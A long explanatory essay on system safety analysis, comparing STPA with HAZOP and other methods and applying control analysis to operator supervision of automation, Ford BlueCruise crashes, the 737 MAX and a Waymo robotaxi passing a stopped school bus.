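A fair test of STPA needs analysts who do not know what went wrong and a way to check their answers. Leveson wrote in 2026 that researchers had made very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the usual method in the process industry. She says many of the published ones compare the work of HAZOP experts with that of people new to STPA, often on a very simple system.

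### The fertiliser plant

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team reviews a plant section by section, looking for deviations from what the designers intended. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, explains that the team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For each deviation, the team works out possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

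Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison. They studied the system that removes carbon dioxide from the process gas at a real fertiliser plant. Computers and operators control this system together. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience had analysed the system and listed 436 actions. Most concerned interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". Independent reviewers then checked the results for gaps.

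The plant had a hydrogen fire after it went into operation. The HAZOP team had not identified that the seal gas supply must be cut off when the methanator, another reactor in the plant, shuts down automatically, and this omission contributed to the fire.

An STPA team then analysed the same system. Its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. They identified the causes of the fire and recommended the same corrective actions that the plant's engineers had worked out after the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, which implies less than a quarter of the person-hours. Its members also knew the plant less well, though they could ask questions during the analysis.

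Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe control logic, missing feedback, or operators' wrong assumptions about the automation. It also overlooked conflicts between controllers, such as when the same condition makes the automation shut down equipment downstream and prompts an operator to open a valve.

The likely reason is that HAZOP analysts look for deviations from the design intent. If the designers never intended the seal gas valve to close, leaving it open is not a deviation. An STPA analyst would ask in which contexts it is dangerous not to close the valve, whatever the designers intended.

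The case shows that a competent, well-reviewed HAZOP can miss a dangerous gap in the requirements that STPA analysts can find without hindsight, but not how often this happens. The HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the comparison began, so it could at best have matched STPA on this incident. To find out which method misses less, researchers would also need to study plants that had an accident after an STPA. Leveson does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is unclear how many unnecessary ones the plant would have had to work through to reach the useful one.

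The inventor of STPA wrote the 2026 summary, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, appears to have co-written the original study. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the result, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would add more than another study by its supporters.

### Mining and flight testing

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. They held a one-day workshop on each, with eight or nine people from the industry.

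Two of the methods were traditional. HAZID is a guided discussion of what could go wrong, and FMECA lists the ways each component can fail and how serious the effects would be. The other two were STPA and SAfER, in which analysts ask how operators might decide what to do, for example by following the procedure, copying a colleague or guessing. Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
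|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The effectiveness scores are too close to separate the methods, especially since the follow-up surveys from the haul truck workshop are missing. Each method had about 75 minutes, and STPA came last, when people were probably tired. The scores are also participants' opinions of how effective the methods were. Hassall and colleagues observed that all four methods produced similar information, and concluded that no single method was enough.

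STPA's low score for ease of learning is more informative, because most participants had used HAZID before but not STPA. Several still liked drawing the control structure together, and one called it a good way to get the team to agree on how the system works. Hassall and colleagues also searched for earlier comparisons. They screened more than 600 papers and kept 20, whose results they describe as "quite equivocal".

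Montes (2016) applied STPA to a US Air Force flight test in his thesis, *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, which Leveson supervised. He compared the results with testers' usual safety planning and surveyed test professionals on how useful STPA was. The survey can show whether testers would adopt STPA, but a record of incidents would be needed to show whether it makes testing safer. Montes also thought that STPA gave analysts too little guidance on how people contribute to accidents, so he extended that part of it.

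### STPA on Google's software

Google's reliability engineers used to rely mainly on error budgets, which limit how much a service may fail in a given period. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article, that this worked well for simple web services. But some of Google's products must now prevent certain losses entirely, so their error budget is zero. Google adopted STAMP and its two methods, STPA and CAST, for these products.

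Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from a USENIX conference (2025). *STPA for Software Systems*, by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, describes work on dozens of critical internal systems over five years. The losses need not be physical. Google's published cases include a CAST analysis of an incident in which Google Maps showed the wrong city names.

Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* presents early use as a main benefit, because engineers can find a design flaw before anyone writes code. The company is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, which suggests the full version was too laborious. In an article by one of its STPA trainers, Google reports increasing success in finding problems before they cause an outage.

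A company is unlikely to keep using a method for five years if its engineers get nothing from it. But the reports come from people who use STPA at Google and teach it, and any careful review of a critical system will find some flaws. To measure what STPA adds, Google would have to have equally skilled engineers review similar systems with another method for the same number of hours.

### Do different analysts get the same results?

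If two analysts apply the same method to the same accident and reach different explanations, the remedies depend on which analyst the company hired. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment on this problem with CAST, Rasmussen's AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that links contributory factors to tasks. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors analysed a 2018 accident in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the analysis four weeks later.

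The researchers compared analyses using four counts. A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both analyses, and a correct rejection (CR) is an option that appears in neither. A false alarm (FA) appears only in the first analysis and a miss (M) only in the second. The four counts go into one coefficient:

> MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the two analyses are unrelated. Suppose two analysts each sort 17 factors into 14 places in a control structure and agree on where nine of them go. That gives 9 hits (H), 8 false alarms (FA), 8 misses (M) and 213 correct rejections (CR), for a coefficient of 0.49. To reach 0.8, the level the researchers consider acceptable, the analysts would have to agree on 14 of the 17.

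| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with each other clearly more when they used CAST than when they used AcciMap or AcciNet, but agreement fell well short of 0.8 for all three methods. The researchers suggest that CAST's control structure and simple categories helped. CAST users also had only 17 factors to sort, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet, so the tasks were not quite the same.

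With CAST, people agreed with their own earlier analysis about as much as they agreed with a colleague. On average, only 43% of the labels they gave to control and feedback failures matched the ones they had given a month before. If the disagreements came from firmly held views about the accident, people should have agreed with themselves much more than with colleagues. The comparison is rough, since only ten of the more experienced participants are in the second column, but it suggests that much of the variation is noise in how people use the categories.

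AcciMap users agreed reasonably well on which level each factor belonged to, but for a typical pair of analysts, only 27% of the arrows between factors matched. This is a serious weakness, because the arrows are supposed to show how a decision high up in a company or government contributed to the accident.

The experiment's task was easier than a real investigation because participants received the list of factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure, both of which investigators have to produce themselves. But the participants had about six hours of training, and only two of the thirty rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high, so experienced users might agree more.

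*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018) found a similar ranking when it compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between analysts using STAMP, by 38% between analysts using AcciMap, and by as little as 8% between the two methods. The paper treats this last figure as a measure of validity, but a low overlap could also mean that each method finds real causes the other misses. In either case, the choice of method influenced the explanation more than the choice of analyst did.

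### Do they find the right things?

Analysts can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also compare the analysts' results with a benchmark, usually an analysis by experts. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA against two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but the validity of all three methods was only weak to moderate, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A longer list of risks is therefore not evidence of a better analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues ran the equivalent test on AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and also found only a weak to moderate match with the experts.

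STPA did better in McCormack and Read's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, which compared four methods, including Hollnagel's FRAM. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result may be due to its analyst's skill.

These tests count false alarms, which the fertiliser study did not report. Their weakness is that they use the experts' list of dangers as the benchmark, so if an analyst lists a danger that the experts overlooked, it counts as a false alarm. The missing valve command at the fertiliser plant would have counted as a false alarm if the HAZOP team's list had been the benchmark. The fertiliser study compared its teams' findings with a real event, which is a better standard, but it used only one event.

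Working in groups may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individual participants performed poorly in a test of Net-HARMS, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses. Pooling several unreliable lists adds false alarms as well as hits, though a team that discusses each entry can remove some of the false alarms. Companies usually carry out hazard analyses in teams, so tests on individuals may underestimate how well the methods work in practice.

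### How much work does it take?

Leveson writes that STPA has turned out cheaper than standard techniques in other industries, especially once people have experience with it, but that its cost still needs to be compared with HAZOP's. The fertiliser study is only one example.

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that STPA takes too much work for complex systems. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and each new control action or operating mode adds unsafe control actions. Engineers then struggle to cover them all or decide which matter most.

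Harel is promoting his own extension of STPA, in which designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and the system checks, while running, that all its parts are in the same scenario. He concedes that this makes the analysis more complex. For systems where an error would not be catastrophic, such as smart home devices, he suggests a lighter version that focuses on changes of state and timing.

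The exponential growth is real, but analysts can limit it by starting with a few broad conditions and adding detail only where the answer depends on it. That takes skill, so a small experienced team might finish in less time than a HAZOP team, while beginners could take much longer. This may be why Leveson and Harel disagree about how much effort the analysis takes.

### Can an analysis do without probabilities?

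STPA also gives no probabilities to help decide which scenarios on a long list to deal with first. In the metro example, it doesn't estimate whether a train is more likely to open its doors while sliding on ice or to have a door jam during an evacuation.

Suppose a train slides into a platform with locked wheels once in 10,000 stops. If the trains make a total of 500 stops a day, doors will open on a moving train about every 20 days. If evacuations happen once every five years and fire jams a door in one in ten of them, a door will jam during an evacuation about once in 50 years. Both can kill, but an operator with money to fix only one this year should start with the sliding train. A regulator who sets a maximum accident rate also needs numbers, because a list of constraints cannot show that the system meets the limit.

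Leveson replies that failure probabilities make little sense for software, because a program does not wear out or stop at random. The usual problem is a flaw in the requirements, as at the English reactor.

Harel gives the example of a 2001 accident in Afghanistan, in which someone replaced the battery of a GPS unit during an attack on a Taliban target. The unit restarted with its own position in place of the target's coordinates. Engineers could have estimated how often batteries run down, but those estimates would not have shown that the unit was designed to reset this way.

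Leveson is also wary of leaving safety assurance until late in a project, when redesign is so expensive that people are under pressure not to find serious problems. The analysis then becomes an attempt to show that the system is safe. She cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which criticised the safety work for setting out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features. However, this is an argument against calculating risk too late or for the wrong reason. Engineers who calculate it early, to compare two designs, are not under the same pressure.

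Analysts who use probabilistic risk assessment answer that a program's response may be fixed, but the situations that trigger it still occur at some rate. Wheels lock on a certain fraction of stops, and batteries run down after a certain number of hours. If the program always does the wrong thing in such a situation, the hazard occurs as often as the situation does. Engineers can often measure that rate, and they already estimate rates for storms and operators' errors.

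This works for flaws that engineers know about, but for unknown flaws they can only observe how the software performs. If a program runs for *n* hours without a dangerous event, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such events is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, they need about three million hours without an event, which is more than 340 years on one machine but about four months on a thousand. The calculation holds only if the program stays the same and conditions in service match those in the test. After a significant update, the earlier hours may no longer count. Leveson is therefore right that a precise probability has little basis for a new design with a very strict target.

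Probabilities are therefore most useful for ranking known scenarios with frequency data. They are much less reliable as proof that a complex system's total risk is below a limit, because the total omits any scenario that nobody listed. At the fertiliser plant, a total based on the HAZOP would have left out the cause of the fire.

Hassall and colleagues propose combining the approaches. Analysts would draw the control structure and find the unsafe control actions as in STPA, then list causes and effects, rate severity and likelihood, and rank the results. A broad category such as "about once a year" needs less evidence than a calculated probability, and others can see and dispute the analyst's guess. But analysts may set a scenario aside because they rate it as very unlikely, as the staff at Moerdijk would have done with the reaction that destroyed their unit.

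## What happens when the operator is left to supervise?

Hazard analyses often rely on a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. The analyst may assign this person an error probability, as in THERP, or model them as a controller, as in STPA. Either way, the design depends on that person responding correctly at short notice after a long time with little to do.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder and more important.

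### The ironies of automation

She argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with what she calls an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting.

Two of these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. To take over, the operator needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what is wrong. Both fade without use. In studies cited by Bainbridge, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent several years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Diagnosis suffers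 too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

Bainbridge concluded from earlier research that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

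The more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator. If the system fails only once every ten years, its operators face a hard problem without the practice that weekly failures would have given them. Bainbridge recommended practice on simulators, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of.

Automation can still make a plant safer, but it can also make it more dangerous if the operators lose too much skill. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous disturbances a year and its practised operators deal with 99 of them, which leaves one loss. Automation then handles all but two disturbances, but the operators are out of practice and fail in half of these, so the plant still has one loss a year. The automation makes this plant safer only if the operators fail in fewer than half of the disturbances left to them.

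Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, most drivers who use partial automation still drive by hand every day, so they probably keep their manual skills. But they may have only seconds to take over, and Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. For drivers, attention is therefore likely to matter more than lost skill.

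### How well do people watch the road?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviews research on what happens when operators are left to supervise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026).

One problem is that people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2019 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, half of the road clips contained a hazard, and participants needed less than half a second of video to reach 80% accuracy. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put a hazard in only 1% of the scenes, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but a stopped car on a motorway at night is much more like the rare hazards in the second.

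People also respond more slowly just after looking away. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared just as drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After looking for more than 1.6 seconds, they took an average of 2 seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were controlling the car themselves, so the study doesn't show how someone supervising automation would respond.

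Studies on real roads suggest that supervising makes people look away more. According to the NTSB, many studies have found that drivers are more likely to do other things, such as handling a phone, when using partial automation than when driving manually. They did so considerably more with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption than with older systems from the same manufacturer. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, since drivers supervised the better system less. In a 2025 study of cars that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

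Victor and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers can watch the road, see a hazard and still fail to act because they expect the car to respond.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash avoidance features such as emergency braking. The study therefore found no sign that partial automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes. However, it covers older systems, and it cannot show whether inattention cancelled out a real benefit or whether there was little benefit to begin with.

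### Two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives an alert, and it slows down if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hands-free drove into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart:

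| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Vehicles ahead | A Honda in the centre lane | A Hyundai and a Toyota in the left lane |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
| Clear view of the hazard | About 12 seconds | At most about 5 seconds |
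| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Camera system's assessment of the driver, last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, each followed by a look at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The camera system still treated him as attentive, because even a 0.2-second look at the road reset its five-second timer. He later told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road.

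The alert eight seconds before impact came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. An attentive driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 125 metres to stop. The driver therefore got a warning in time to stop, but it was about where he was looking, not about the Honda. A brief glance was enough to clear the alert, and he went back to the screen.

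In Philadelphia, the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped behind it to help. The camera system recorded the Ford driver's eyes as facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB put another person in the same position in the same model and had him look straight at a phone held there. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time. The NTSB could not examine the driver's phone, so it calls phone use likely rather than certain.

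She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. A car ahead of her had swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash, so she may have had less than five seconds to see the stopped cars.

### Why didn't the cars brake?

Two systems in each Ford could have braked. The cruise control slows for vehicles ahead, but Ford designed it not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and if the Ford brakes for nothing, the driver behind may hit it. Like the braking logic at Warsaw, the rule reduces one risk, being hit from behind, but increases another, hitting a stopped vehicle.

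Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that works at any speed above 3 mph. It brakes only if the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence score. The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module meant to record sensor detections saved nothing, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. Removing the 65 mph rule therefore might not have prevented either crash.

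Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the driver was the only controller that could be expected to stop for a stationary car at night. The designers had not managed to automate this task and left it to the driver, even though the rest of the design encouraged the driver to relax.

The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not mention the 65 mph rule. The NTSB concludes that the San Antonio driver understood the system's functions and limitations, since he had driven more than 11,000 miles in the car. But that experience may have misled him, because each time the cruise control slowed for a car in front, he had more reason to expect it to do so again. He probably knew that he was supposed to watch the road, but he may not have known that at 75 mph the car would not respond to a stationary vehicle.

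### Driver failure or inadequate control?

The NTSB names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It attributes that failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. For San Antonio, it lists the contributing factors as the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position. For Philadelphia, it lists the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control with BlueCruise.

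The findings also criticise the camera system, the option to switch off emergency braking, the use of hands-free mode in work zones, and the lack of federal guidance for partial automation. Neither statement of probable cause mentions the camera system or the missing guidance.

A Ford spokesperson, quoted by Skores in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That fits the evidence, apart from the missing recording in San Antonio, which did not cause the crash. But the cruise control followed its rule and the timer reset as designed, so a more reliable car with the same design would have crashed too.

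A control analysis can include all of these facts without choosing between the driver and the manufacturer:

| Controller | Responsibility | Weakness in these crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Watch the road and brake when necessary | Did not look at the road for long enough, or probably looked at a phone |
| Cruise control | Slow for vehicles ahead | Did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
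| Emergency braking | Brake if the driver does not | Sensors too uncertain at night and at high speed |
| Camera system | Keep the driver's attention on the road | Accepted a 0.2-second glance and could not distinguish a phone from the road |
| Ford | Decide when and how drivers may use BlueCruise | Allowed hands-free driving at speeds where it did not expect emergency braking to work in such conditions |
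| Federal regulators | Set standards and learn from crashes | Had no guidelines for partial automation and no rule requiring cars to record its use |

The table shows that these safeguards depended on each other. The cruise control could ignore stationary cars because the driver was supervising it, and Ford could let the driver take their hands off the wheel because a camera system monitored the driver. But the camera measured where the driver was looking, while safety depended on whether the driver had noticed what was ahead.

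The same analysis shows that regulators lacked feedback. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. US manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation, but only once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents and Tesla 2,439. The difference probably has more to do with how often each company's cars report crashes automatically than with which cars are safer. The NTSB had asked for better crash data in 2017 and for driver monitoring standards in 2020. In 2025 the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, dropped a plan to propose recording requirements for partial automation.

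### Which changes would have helped?

A long list of weaknesses can include some that made no difference to the accident, as it did in the Moerdijk analysis. For example, drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Letting drivers do this is a bad idea in a system that already makes inattention more likely, but neither driver had done it, so forcing emergency braking to stay on would have changed nothing in these two crashes.

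Speed mattered a great deal in Philadelphia. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view, and emergency braking would have been more likely to work, since the car had done well in tests at up to about 50 mph. Ford's cars can adjust their cruising speed to the limit, but this feature is optional with BlueCruise and can be set to allow 20 mph over. At that setting, she could still have driven through the work zone at 65 mph.

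Better monitoring might have helped in both cases. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, a car has to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. Under the two-second rule, the San Antonio driver's last three glances would not have reset the count. The camera system saved only five seconds of data, so it is not known whether he looked up for longer just after the final alert.

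Automatic braking can also take over more of the task. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, the brakes only have to activate. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary car at about 39 mph. A study the NTSB cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

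Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Some systems share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely, and research cited by the NTSB found that this keeps drivers more engaged. It works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a company that sells a hands-free feature would have to give it up.

### What about the drunk driver?

The control reading fits the Philadelphia crash least well. The driver was drunk, travelling 27 mph over the limit in a work zone and probably using a phone, all of which would have been dangerous in a car without automation. About three in ten US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol, and most of those drivers presumably had no hands-free system.

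A control analysis treats her as a controller whose ability to observe and act was reduced. The analysis then covers what should have kept her from driving in that condition. Laws and police are controls of this kind, but neither stopped her that night. The car's camera system was not designed to detect impairment. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology against impaired driving in new cars, but the department missed the deadline.

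These questions are useful because other drunk people will get into cars. But the analysis also has to include her dangerous choice and its role in causing two deaths. Leaving that out would make the explanation incomplete, just as leaving out the camera would. STAMP helps engineers prevent losses and does not measure guilt. A court can hold the driver fully responsible for driving drunk while engineers change the car so that the next drunk driver does less harm.

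BlueCruise probably made the phone easier to use by letting her hold 71 mph without steering, but it is unclear from one crash how much the system contributed. Without it, she might have put the phone down to steer, or she might have left the lane a mile earlier.

### The pilots Boeing expected

Boeing made a similar assumption about people when it designed the 737 MAX. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

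Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes while the nose was dropping. Boeing had not told the Indonesian crew that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, but then could not trim the fast-moving aircraft by hand.

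The assumption had some basis, because a day before the Indonesian crash another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. But a safeguard that works for only some crews is not good enough when the alternative is a crash.

Unlike the BlueCruise crashes, these accidents began with a component failure, so a fault tree could have included them. But an analyst who accepted Boeing's assumption would have entered too small a probability of error in the branch for the pilots' response. Bell and Swain's tables were weakest for this sort of diagnosis.

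### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person protects the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from cases that include Three Mile Island.

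The term makes two claims that can be checked separately: that the person had little control, and that they took blame that belonged elsewhere.

The best-known case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which volunteers analysed in the experiment on CAST and AcciMap. A car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

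In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The blame fell as Elish's idea predicts, since the only person convicted was the one nearest the crash. Elish's claim that the operator has little control is more doubtful here, because she had a brake pedal and could have used it if she had been looking. But Uber had given her a task that research since the 1940s had shown people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was using her phone.

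In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had little practical control because they had seconds to diagnose a fault that their training had not covered. Some commentators blamed them, but this did not protect Boeing for long. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing had to redesign MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

In San Antonio the driver had the brake, a clear view and a warning, so his control was not limited in the way the pilots' was. But he had no reason to think he needed to look up at that moment. The NTSB named him as the cause and left the camera system out of its statement of probable cause. This shifts some attention away from Ford, though the NTSB's findings and recommendations shift much of it back.

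The term fits the Philadelphia driver worst, because she took several serious risks unrelated to how Ford designed its cameras and deserved most of the blame she received. Ford's design could still have been inadequate, since the driver's responsibility does not reduce the manufacturer's.

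## Where does control lie when there is no driver?

The driver in Philadelphia had a brake pedal, though she was in no state to use it. A robotaxi is a taxi with an automated driving system and no driver. People still control it, but from a distance. Some answer questions the car sends them, while others write its software, decide where the fleet may drive or regulate the company. The best-documented test of this arrangement involves school buses in Austin, Texas, and robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

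### From the car to the regulator

The automated driving system is the lowest-level controller in a robotaxi service. Its sensors locate other vehicles and people, and its process model includes a prediction of what each will do next.

When the system has low confidence, it can request help from a remote human agent, which Waymo compared in 2024 to phoning a friend. The agent looks at live images from the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The agent's process model is limited by what the car transmits.

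Software engineers control the cars through releases, which can change how the whole fleet behaves. They learn about problems from driving data, complaints and traffic citations. Fleet managers decide where and when the cars drive, and can bar them from a road or stop the service. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can order an urgent software change or restrict driving, and a Safety Board decides on recalls.

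The regulators are above the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can demand a recall, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a company's permit. School districts and the police have less power over the company, but they often see a problem first.

The car can correct an error within a fraction of a second, and an agent can do so within seconds or minutes. A software change takes weeks and a federal investigation takes months. If a child steps off a bus, only the car and perhaps the agent can act in time, and both depend on rules that the slower controllers set.

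### The bus on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and its two stop arms out. The road had two lanes in each direction and no barrier between the two directions, and Texas law required drivers to stop.

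An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo car's right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

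Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026), a news aggregator's article, calls this an example of human support errors and says the agent confirmed that no children were present, but the agent was asked about signals. The NTSB has not determined a cause, and its investigation was still open in November 2026. The agent's answer was wrong, but calling it human error would end the inquiry at the agent's mistake, as Heinrich would have done.

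### Is an answer a control action?

If remote assistance is only advice, the agent gave the car false feedback, and the car took the unsafe control action of driving past the bus. But the car had stopped, and it moved only after the agent answered. If its software always drives on after a "No", that answer is in effect a command to drive, even if the agent's job is officially to advise.

An STPA table for remote assistance should therefore include the entry "The agent answers 'No' while the bus's signals are active". It should also include a late answer, because a "No" that was true when the agent looked may be false by the time the car moves. If the agent doesn't answer, the car stays where it is, which is safe for the students but may block the road.

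One possible reason a competent agent would give that answer is the wording of the question. It combines two questions, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" is correct if the answer to either is no. It is also unclear whether a stop arm counts as a signal. Nothing in the question indicates that the car is about to move, and an agent who thinks the task is to label a picture might answer less carefully.

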